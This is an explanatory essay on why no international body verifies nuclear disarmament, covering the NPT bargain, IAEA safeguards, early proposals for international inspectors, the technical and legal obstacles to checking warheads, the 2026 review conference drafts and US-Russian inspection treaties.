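# Why no international body verifies nuclear disarmament

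## What verifying nuclear disarmament involves, and which nuclear tasks have a body

Nuclear disarmament verification means checking that a state has reduced or eliminated its nuclear weapons as it said it would. No international body has this as a standing task. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects reactors and fuel plants to confirm that civilian uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. Both these inspections and the lack of a body to verify disarmament stem from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

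Caughley's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, divides verification into monitoring what the parties do, analysing any evidence of a breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred. The last step is a judgement, and Fetter and Oelrich (2010), in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, expect that it will rarely produce a clear yes or no.

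### The NPT bargain and today's arsenals

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Because the date has passed, no other state can qualify, so any others that join do so as non-nuclear-weapon states.

In Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire such weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. They keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and Article VI requires every party, including the five, to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls this exchange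 a "grand bargain" in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in which other states forgo nuclear weapons if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. The bargain was lopsided from the start, because the non-nuclear-weapon states had to forgo weapons at once, while the nuclear-weapon states only had to negotiate over giving up theirs.

Four more states have nuclear weapons without that status. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the nine arsenals in January 2026 as follows.

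| State | Nuclear-weapon state under the NPT | Warheads in military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Yes | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | Yes | 620 | 620 |
| France | Yes | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 225 | 225 |
| India | No | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | No | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | No | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | No | 60 | 60 |
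| World | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are outsiders' estimates, based on satellite images, official statements and guesses at how much bomb material each state has produced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the same world total, but largely the same analysts produced both counts, so the match is not an independent check. The total has fallen far from its peak of about 70,300 in 1986. It still falls a little each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of warheads available for use rose by roughly 130 during 2025.

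The estimates are also getting harder to make. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, ending the declarations analysts had relied on for those two countries.

### An inspector for one promise

Under Article III, the IAEA verifies the promise that the non-nuclear-weapon states made. Each of them must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. In UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the article specifies the agency, the purpose of the inspections, the material they cover and a timetable. States that joined at the outset had 180 days to open talks with the IAEA, and an agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of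 the start of talks. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but they have volunteered some civilian facilities, and the IAEA may choose which of these to inspect.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of general and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control". That final phrase is the closest the article comes to mentioning verification, and grammatically it applies to the future treaty on general disarmament. The article does not create an agency, set a deadline for a result or list what should be counted.

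Article V of the treaty, on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (an idea people took seriously in 1968), calls for "an appropriate international body with adequate representation of non-nuclear-weapon States", although no such body existed yet. The treaty has no equivalent provision for a disarmament body. The parties hold a review conference, normally every five years, but it has no inspectors, and the one that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document.

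*The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Chalmers, 2015) points out that the IAEA's statute would let it take on disarmament work if states asked. Nothing in the NPT requires them to ask. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, still describes verified disarmament on a global scale as "a hypothetical construct". There has been more progress on related nuclear tasks.

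| Task | Legal basis | Body | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that non-nuclear-weapon states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons | NPT, Article III | IAEA | UNODA |
| Detecting nuclear test explosions | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, not yet in force | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization; its monitoring network runs, but it cannot yet inspect sites | Mayhew and colleagues |
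| Checking that states give up their nuclear weapons | NPT, Article VI, a duty to negotiate | None; the 2017 ban treaty provides for an authority that its parties have yet to designate | Mayhew and colleagues |

### Missiles and civilian material: the well-understood part

A disarmament inspectorate would examine delivery vehicles, fissile material, warheads, and anything a state has chosen not to declare. Delivery vehicles are the missiles and bombers that carry warheads, and the submarines that launch some of the missiles. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

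Delivery vehicles are the easiest to verify, mostly because they are big. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine in port. Early arms control treaties limited only what each side could verify from outside by such "national technical means", which also include radar and the interception of missile test signals. Fetter and Oelrich note that these means have never been able to track individual warheads. Negotiators also had a military reason to focus on delivery vehicles, since the treaties were meant to keep either superpower from launching a disarming surprise attack, and a warhead in a storage bunker can't be used in one. They therefore counted launchers and included warheads indirectly, through agreed accounting rules.

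Counting missiles and bombers loses its value as a measure of disarmament as warhead numbers approach zero, because states would keep many similar missiles and aircraft for conventional war.

Civilian fissile material is the other part that inspectors know how to verify. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring material on site, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping them under surveillance (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). The IAEA had done this for more than five decades by 2011, when Acton's *Verification Challenges* called that experience "a huge head start" for a disarmament regime.

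But most bomb-usable uranium lies outside that system. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them, and only about 10 tonnes were under international safeguards or other monitoring. A larger share of separated plutonium was covered, about 160 of 565 tonnes.

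### Warheads, and what an inspector must not learn

Acton wrote in 2011 that no state had ever put a warhead through verified dismantlement. The obstacle is secrecy of a kind that civilian inspectors seldom meet. To check a container of reactor fuel, an inspector can weigh it, take a sample and measure the enrichment. The same measurements on a warhead would reveal how it works. *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout* (Carlson 2018) lists the classified facts as the warhead's shape, mass and isotopic composition, which are roughly what an inspector would want to know.

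Chalmers distinguishes two legal barriers to sharing information. Information is "sensitive" if passing it to an unauthorised person would break a country's own secrecy laws. It is "proliferative" if passing it from a nuclear-weapon state to a non-nuclear-weapon state would violate Article I or Article II of the NPT. A government can waive its own secrecy laws but not the treaty. Neither article contains the word "information", but the prohibition follows from Article I's ban on assisting a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make a weapon and Article II's ban on receiving such assistance.

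The need to protect warhead designs affects who could do the inspecting. If Americans examined a Russian warhead, they could learn Russian secrets. Including inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states, such as Norway or Brazil, would also raise a problem under the NPT, yet those states would need an international team to see for themselves that the nuclear-weapon states had kept their word. Fetter and Oelrich suggest drawing the technical staff from the existing nuclear-weapon states plus a few non-nuclear-weapon states with spotless records and a high level of expertise. That would limit the spread of design knowledge, but most of the world would have to trust the inspectors' findings.

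The alternative is to let inspectors check an object without seeing its secret details. In Carlson's outline, an inspector first confirms that the object has a few agreed attributes, such as a mass within a certain range and a plausible radiation signature. An information barrier, a device that measures the object but displays only a yes or a no, can keep the readings hidden. Inspectors then use seals and monitoring during storage and dismantlement to confirm that what comes out corresponds to what went in. Finally, the owner changes the form and composition of the fissile material until nothing about it is secret, and something close to ordinary IAEA safeguards can apply. The special difficulty therefore lasts only until that conversion is complete, and Acton thought a "good enough" solution for this period was within reach.

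### Hidden stocks, and how much certainty is enough

Even if all of that works, a state that wanted to cheat could leave some warheads off the list instead of trying to fool the inspectors at the dismantlement plant. Acton calls detecting such stocks the biggest single challenge in verifying disarmament, and the one that had attracted the least attention.

Carlson borrows the terms "correct" and "complete" from IAEA practice. A declaration is correct if the items on it are what the state says they are, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors can establish correctness by measurement. To establish completeness, they would have to prove that no hidden stock exists, so the best they can do is work out what traces one would leave and look hard for those.

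Warheads leave very few signs that can be detected from a distance. The US National Academies estimate that instruments can detect radiation from unshielded weapon material only within roughly 100 metres or less, and the material is easy to shield. They judge that satellites and other remote methods would probably miss a secret store, and that the most reliable way to find one is through someone who knows about it and reveals it.

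Inspectors could also use accounting. If they knew how much fissile material a state had ever produced, they could subtract what it now declares and see whether any was missing. But the uncertainties are large. The fissile materials panel estimates Russia's weapons uranium at 672 tonnes, give or take 120. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly what one bomb takes, as 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At weapon-grade enrichment, 120 tonnes is more than 4,000 such quantities, nearly as many as the warheads in Russia's present stockpile. Access to Russian production records would presumably narrow the range considerably, but Acton expects some discrepancy to remain even in states that are entirely honest.

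The remaining option is inspection on suspicion, and its record is discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first fourteen years, despite public accusations of cheating. By Acton's account, the IAEA had used its similar power only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. The agency did not try in Syria, where the evidence of a secret reactor was very strong. States fear a retaliatory demand, the agency fears another refusal, and everyone worries about what happens if the inspectors find nothing. Acton proposes making such inspections routine, so that requesting one is no longer an accusation.

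Whether all this rules out disarmament depends on how much certainty one demands. Fetter and Oelrich concede that no party could be absolutely confident at the outset that every weapon was gone. They argue for the standard that the US negotiator Paul Nitze applied to an earlier missile treaty, which was that verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. In their view, a handful of hidden bombs would not be militarily significant, because a cheater would have to reveal them to coerce anyone, and would then have perhaps six months to two years before other states rebuilt their own arsenals. To exploit that time, the cheater would need several dozen weapons, possibly a hundred. Fetter and Oelrich also examine some 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and find none in which those weapons clearly had a significant influence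 on the outcome.

They admit that this history is only suggestive, since it leaves out any crisis that nuclear weapons prevented. The argument also depends heavily on other states responding quickly and together. Acton, who also thinks that imperfect verification could suffice if enforcement were good, observed that the world's response to treaty violations "could hardly be called swift, certain or effective". Even the relaxed standard would be hard for inspectors to meet. If the threshold is a hundred hidden weapons, the present uncertainty about Russian uranium is about forty times too large.

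## The NPT's Article VI: a duty to negotiate with no inspector

By the time diplomats wrote Article VI, governments had been discussing international inspectors for nuclear disarmament for more than twenty years. The United States proposed a powerful inspectorate in 1946. In 1961 both superpowers agreed, on paper, to create one with access to any place it needed to see.

### The inspectors of 1946 and 1961

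In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. His plan drew on work that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had led for the State Department. The department's advisers had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because if each government ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, visiting inspectors could never be sure where all the material was going. The authority would therefore own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining onwards, and would only license and inspect the harmless ones. Any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose, so cheating would be easy to recognise.

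Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. The international authority would then receive the know-how for producing atomic energy, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch therefore wanted an international staff that understood bombs, but the NPT prohibits nuclear-weapon states from teaching bomb design to inspectors from most countries.

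The UN commission endorsed the main lines of the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The main dispute was whether disarmament or controls should come first. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before working out controls. Only the United States had any, and its arsenal was tiny. Christopher Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, counts two weapons at the end of 1945 and 50 in July 1948, none of the 50 assembled. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and Moscow would not give up its veto. Nor did Moscow want an authority with a Western majority running part of Soviet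 industry, especially while the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a weaker control commission that would periodically inspect declared mines and plants. The Western members thought this inadequate, and the UN commission gave up in 1949.

The second proposed body, the International Disarmament Organization, got further than the first, though only on paper. On 20 September 1961 John McCloy, for the United States, and Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, issued a joint statement of principles for "general and complete disarmament", under which states would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. Disarmament would take place under "strict and effective international control" from beginning to end. The organization would include every party and verify disarmament, and its inspectors would have "unrestricted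 access without veto to all places as necessary". The UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the principles that December.

McCloy and Zorin left one dispute out of the statement and described it in letters to each other the same day. The United States wanted inspectors to verify the weapons a state kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin replied that this would be control over armaments instead of control over disarmament, and so a licence to spy. The Soviet Union had a military reason to object, because secrecy hid the fact that it then had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. But an inspector who sees only the weapons being destroyed can't tell how many remain, and verification experts still struggle with this problem of hidden stocks.

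The argument continued in the draft treaties that both governments submitted in 1962 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. Each draft proposed disarmament in three stages and an International Disarmament Organization. Under the Soviet draft, states would scrap all their delivery vehicles in the first stage and their nuclear weapons in the second, and would complete all three stages in four years. The organisation's inspectors would watch the destruction at each stage, but they would be free to go anywhere only after disarmament was complete.

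The US draft was slower. States would cut their delivery vehicles and other major weapons by 30 per cent in the first three years, halve what remained in the next three, and eliminate the rest in a final stage of no fixed length. The United States suggested inspecting by zones to check retained weapons without exposing every base at once. Each state would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons were in each. Other parties would then pick some zones for full inspection, and the share of territory open to inspectors would grow as arsenals shrank.

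The compromise was clever, but it still required the Soviet Union to open territory to inspectors while the United States kept most of its weapons. The United States would not give up all its missiles in the first stage because the Soviet Union had large armies in Europe. Neither draft came close to agreement, and the committee moved on to partial measures, including a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

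### How specific measures became good faith

The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Geneva committee, and both wanted a non-proliferation treaty that set no conditions for their own arsenals. They said that linking non-proliferation to disarmament could make both efforts fail. The Soviet ambassador argued in 1965 against making non-proliferation "dependent on the solution of a whole series of other complex problems". Most of what follows comes from an article Ford wrote while he was a senior US State Department official defending the US reading of the treaty, but the sequence of proposals is still clear enough.

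India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) made the strongest demands, asking for the treaty to be tied to disarmament measures, including cuts in existing stocks of nuclear weapons. The committee's other six non-aligned members did not support them. In September 1965 all eight issued a joint memorandum calling for a treaty "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and to limit, reduce and eliminate nuclear stocks. The phrase "or followed by" was a major concession because it let the nuclear powers have their treaty first. India's ambassador, V.C. Trivedi, explained that the eight were not asking for disarmament as part of the treaty itself. The United Arab Republic and Burma nevertheless called for an article requiring certain disarmament steps, without success.

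The United States instead offered a review clause, under which the parties would meet after some years and could raise concerns about rising nuclear stocks. This became the review conference. Several delegations that opposed specific disarmament requirements pointed to it as the remedy for states dissatisfied with progress.

In 1967 Canada suggested that the nuclear powers at least make a "clear and compelling declaration of intent". The superpowers' draft that year put such a declaration in the preamble, where it would bind nobody. Most of the committee's non-nuclear members wanted more. Mexico proposed an operative article under which the nuclear-weapon states would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards agreements that included a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the liquidation of stockpiles.

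The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate but removed the list of measures. Article VI of their January 1968 draft required every party, not only the nuclear-weapon states, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race, on disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Sweden pressed for a little more urgency, and the final text of 11 March 1968 added "at an early date" and specified nuclear disarmament. The US negotiator Gerard Smith later explained that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement", since nobody could predict how the talks would go.

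Ford concludes that the drafters considered specific obligations and rejected them, and the negotiating record supports him. The record is weaker evidence of what the other parties thought they had obtained, because they gave way after both superpowers warned that insisting on concrete steps could leave them with no treaty.

The non-aligned states spent these three years arguing over what the nuclear powers should do. Ford's account of the talks contains no proposal for a body to check that they had done it. One reason may be that a plan for such a body already existed. The 1961 principles called for "strict and effective international control" and an International Disarmament Organization. The NPT's preamble also envisages the elimination of nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament, so a diplomat in 1968 could reasonably have assumed that the future treaty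 would supply the inspectors. The drafters kept the 1961 phrase in Article VI, but nobody has since negotiated the treaty that was meant to create the inspecting body.

### What an inspector could measure

If the parties appointed an inspector to verify compliance with Article VI as written, it could collect plenty of facts, but few of them would establish whether a state was complying.

| Wording of Article VI | What an inspector could record | What would remain open |
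|---|---|---|
| "Each of the Parties" | Which of the 191 parties take part in talks | What a state with no nuclear weapons has to do |
| "undertakes to pursue negotiations" | Proposals, meetings and attendance | Whether a state has done enough if nobody will negotiate with it |
| "in good faith" | Offers, refusals and changes of position | Whether the state wants an agreement |
| "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | Warhead numbers and new weapons, given access | What counts as an arms race, and when "early" has passed |
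| "to nuclear disarmament" | Warheads dismantled and remaining, given access | How few are enough, and by when |
| "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control" | Whether such a treaty exists | Who would exercise the control, until the parties to that treaty decide |

Unlike civilian safeguards, Article VI sets no figure that inspectors could check against a measurement. Its only reference to time, "at an early date", applies to ending the arms race and not to disarmament, as Ford points out.

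Even a perfect count of warheads could mislead about compliance with Article VI, because the duty is to negotiate. On Ford's reading, a state complies if it sincerely seeks talks while its arsenal keeps growing, but might technically be in breach if it ends an arms race without pursuing negotiations. He thinks the second outcome is obviously better and suggests that ending the arms race would simply remove it from the agenda. That is sensible, but it departs from the plain text he relies on elsewhere.

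Good faith is even harder to assess. Ford accepts that judging it is "necessarily subjective", that the evidence will mostly be circumstantial, and that no government will admit to negotiating in bad faith. He also warns that far more states would fail a strict test than its supporters intend, since every party has a duty to pursue general disarmament and most are doing nothing about it.

### A duty to try or a duty to conclude

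The best-known rival to Ford's reading comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. In July 1996 it gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. But they agreed unanimously that states must negotiate on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring those talks "to a conclusion". They read Article VI as requiring both negotiation and "a precise result".

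The court also applied the words "under strict and effective international control" to nuclear disarmament itself, whereas Article VI applies them to a future treaty on general disarmament. On that reading, states could not meet the duty by scrapping their weapons in private, because they must also achieve international control.

Ford objects that the opinion was advisory, so it binds no one. He adds that neither the World Health Assembly nor the General Assembly, which had both sent the court questions, had asked about Article VI, so the passage was a side remark and may have exceeded the court's powers. He also argues that the drafters knew how to write firm duties, as they did when non-nuclear-weapon states undertook "to accept" safeguards, but chose "pursue" here. Finally, he argues that an agreement takes at least two parties, so if Article VI required one, a state that negotiated honestly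 with a stubborn rival would break the law through no fault of its own.

The procedural complaints are the least persuasive. The court put the finding in the operative part of its opinion. Ford quotes Judge Stephen Schwebel calling it a mere "dictum", but Schwebel voted for it. The objection about blame can also be answered, because a group can fail to do what it jointly promised regardless of which members were at fault. Ford partly concedes this when he allows that the parties might be collectively in violation.

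His argument from the text is much better, and older case law supports it. In 1931 the court's predecessor ruled in a railway dispute between Lithuania and Poland that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement. But it also held that states under such an obligation must pursue the talks as far as possible with a view to agreeing. In 1969 the present court added, in a case about the North Sea seabed, that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it.

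Those rulings set a stricter standard for trying to negotiate than Ford does. He argues that a state can comply even if no negotiations take place, because it may have no willing partner. That could be true of any one state, but hardly of all five nuclear-weapon states at once, because if all five were willing, each would have partners.

Kiernan (2012), in *"Disarmament" Under the NPT*, looks for a position between the two. He observes that "nuclear disarmament" can mean either the end state of zero weapons or a step towards it, and that the article requires negotiation only on "measures relating to" it. Negotiated partial cuts in warheads, weapons on alert, and the capacity to destroy the same target several times over would therefore count as compliance. His openly diplomatic aim is to stop other governments complaining that the United States ignores its side of the bargain, while preserving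 US flexibility. He also admits that he worked only from the English text, although the Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions have equal authority.

Kiernan's reading is the most useful of the three for an inspector, who could in principle count warheads and check alert levels. The court's reading provides an end point to verify but no schedule for reaching it. Ford's reading requires an observer to judge whether a state is sincere, though measuring cuts to its arsenal would help with that too. Ford himself relies heavily on how far the United States has reduced its arsenal since the Cold War when he argues that its record is "excellent".

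No court has settled what Article VI requires. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because those three had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three without reaching the merits, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case, the only one against an NPT party, the judges split eight to eight and the president again cast the deciding vote.

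Governments still accuse each other of violating the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that Iran's delegate at the 2026 review conference called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation", while the US delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator". The US delegate could cite an inspectorate, the IAEA, whose board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but Iran's delegate had only his own reading of Article VI to rely on.

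### Attempts to add checking

Once the treaty's text was fixed, states that wanted disarmament checked had to work through the review conferences. The conferences decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal, including the nuclear-weapon states whose arsenals would be examined.

The 2000 conference produced the most ambitious result. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps to implement Article VI. Under these steps, nuclear-weapon states were to put fissile material they no longer needed for military purposes under IAEA "or other relevant international verification" as soon as practicable, and all parties were to report regularly. The thirteenth step was to develop further the verification capabilities that disarmament agreements would need, but the parties did not decide who should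 develop or use them.

Ford denies that the steps changed anyone's legal obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can later agree on what it means. Ford accepts that the 2000 conference could have done so, but he finds nothing in its final document to suggest that it did. He also asks what "as soon as practicable" could mean to anyone assessing compliance.

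In 2010 the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions, the last substantive outcome agreed at a review conference. They committed to applying the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency. They also encouraged all states to support legally binding arrangements, in the context of the IAEA, to verify that surplus military material had been permanently removed from weapons use, and stressed the importance of cooperation on "efficient verification capabilities". None of these provisions required a nuclear-weapon state to admit inspectors.

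The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, called for a standing committee to monitor and verify the disarmament steps that nuclear-weapon states take on their own or through bilateral agreements, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023). The bloc also asked for the IAEA to be involved in developing verification measures. The committee would have let the other NPT parties check reductions that the nuclear-weapon states said they were already making, but it would not have forced anyone to disarm. This fairly modest request is the closest any large group of NPT parties has come to demanding an inspector for disarmament.

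The movement wanted the committee in place by the 2020 review conference, which the pandemic delayed until 2022. The conference's draft final document contained a promise to support "initiatives to develop multilateral disarmament verification" and further conceptual and practical work. This meant more of the study that expert groups were already doing. Even that promise was never adopted, because Russia blocked the document over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it was occupying.

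### The drafts of 2026

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 6 May. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was unusually early. The closest record of how the wording then changed is *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an anonymous, unofficial comparison. It calls for some caution, but its quotations match the UN's summary where the two overlap.

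By that account, the first draft described verification as essential to full compliance with the treaty's "object and purpose", and said its form in any disarmament agreement should depend on the agreement's "purposes, scope and nature". The revision of 13 May called verification essential to "full implementation" and left its form to "the parties to that agreement". The second change matters more. An agreement's purposes can be an argument for outside inspectors, because the rest of the world has an interest in the result. If the parties alone decide, two nuclear-armed states can agree to inspect each other and exclude everyone else. The revision also changed "welcomes" to "notes" in its reference to a UN group of verification experts.

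The argument between Ford and the court also resurfaced in the drafting. The first draft included a duty to "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on general and complete disarmament. A week later, the revised paragraph omitted that phrase and followed the wording of Article VI almost exactly. The revision made a similar but smaller change to a passage on reporting. The first draft had recognised that non-nuclear-weapon states face extensive inspection and called for "commensurate" reporting on disarmament, and the revision kept the call for reporting but dropped the word "commensurate".

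The next version, dated 17 May, moved the commitment to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency from the operative text to the preamble, according to a companion *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026). Viet then cut the document by more than half. The draft of 21 May had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93, and no longer mentioned New START, the expired US-Russian treaty, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026).

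That draft did contain one new form of scrutiny, a session at each review conference on the national report of each of the five nuclear-weapon states. The UN disarmament office would have collected questions from other parties in advance. Elbahtimy calls this the most concrete element in the text and notes that the five had been reluctant to accept anything like it. They would have had to hear questions in public, but the questioners would have had no means of checking the answers.

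The fourth and last revision still mentioned verification and Article VI. But according to the United Nations, it no longer contained the first draft's passages on a moratorium on producing fissile material or on dismantling and converting the plants that make it. Those commitments were among the easier ones to inspect, since the IAEA already knows how to monitor an enrichment plant.

Viet never put this text to the conference for adoption. He singled out one obstacle, a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on keeping the line and Iran refused to accept it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes the same pattern in 2015 and 2022, when a single regional issue also caused the deadlock.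 So the verification paragraphs did not block the document, because by then they required so little that states had little left to oppose.

On the last afternoon, the United States tried to save the section on strengthening the review process by proposing it as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected to splitting the package, and the proposal failed. That morning, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a transcript of the session, the parties had agreed to hold the next review conference in New York in 2031. They had also asked the UN disarmament office to provide information, on request, to help the five nuclear-weapon states divide their share of the costs.

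## US-Russian inspections: reductions checked by the two parties alone

The deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals took place outside the NPT's review process. From the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, destroyed thousands of missiles and retired tens of thousands of warheads. They checked part of this by sending inspectors to each other's missile bases. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited some Soviet missiles, also became parties to the earlier treaties. No international body took part, and no treaty allowed one side to watch the other dismantle a warhead.

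### From satellites to factory gates

The superpowers' first agreements had no inspectors. In the early 1960s they discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The SALT I agreement of 1972, under which they stopped building new silos for intercontinental missiles, relied entirely on satellites and other national technical means for verification.

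Inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. Both sides had to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the listed bases to confirm the starting numbers, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and came back to check that the bases had closed. Each side also stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

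The treaty did not require the two parties to destroy any warheads. Before scrapping a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and the guidance system.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty lasted thirteen years, until 2001. When the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it could no longer send inspectors. Mayhew and colleagues argue that the treaty collapsed in 2019 partly because the two governments did not make full use of its joint commission. The researchers advise raising such suspicions early and in private, before governments take fixed public positions.

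The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which ran from 1994 to 2009, extended these methods to long-range weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the later treaty, lists twelve kinds of START I inspection and exhibition. (In an exhibition, one side displays a weapon so the other can learn its distinguishing features.) American inspectors also stayed at the factory in Votkinsk to count mobile missiles as they left.

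START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but nobody counted the actual warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied by an agreed number for that type of missile, usually the most warheads it had carried in a test. Four US submarines that had stopped carrying ballistic missiles were still counted as having 24 each, with eight warheads per missile, so the US total included 768 warheads that the submarines did not carry. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the final START I data, from July 2009, showed the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads when the Pentagon put the real figure below 2,200.

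Inspectors could look at a missile's front end to check that it held no more than the agreed number of warheads, but the covers that hid the warheads caused arguments. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) records that the United States held a special demonstration to show that its Trident missiles carried no more than eight warheads. In another case, described in a U.S. Department of Defense document, Russia was to allow extra measurements of the 229-centimetre cover it used on its SS-25 missile. These seemingly petty disputes show that the two sides could settle awkward details when both wanted the inspections to work.

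| Treaty | In force | Limits | How the parties counted warheads | On-site checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | They did not | Inspections and factory monitoring until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 delivery vehicles, 6,000 warheads | An agreed number for each type of missile or bomber | Many kinds of inspection, plus factory monitoring |
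| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700–2,200 warheads | Each side used its own definition | None of its own |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 800 launchers and bombers, 1,550 warheads | The actual number on each missile, and one for each bomber | Up to 18 inspections a year, none after March 2020 |

### New START's limits and declarations

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to get down to three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers; and 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. The last limit was meant to stop either country from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. Both sides met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they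 extended the treaty for five years.

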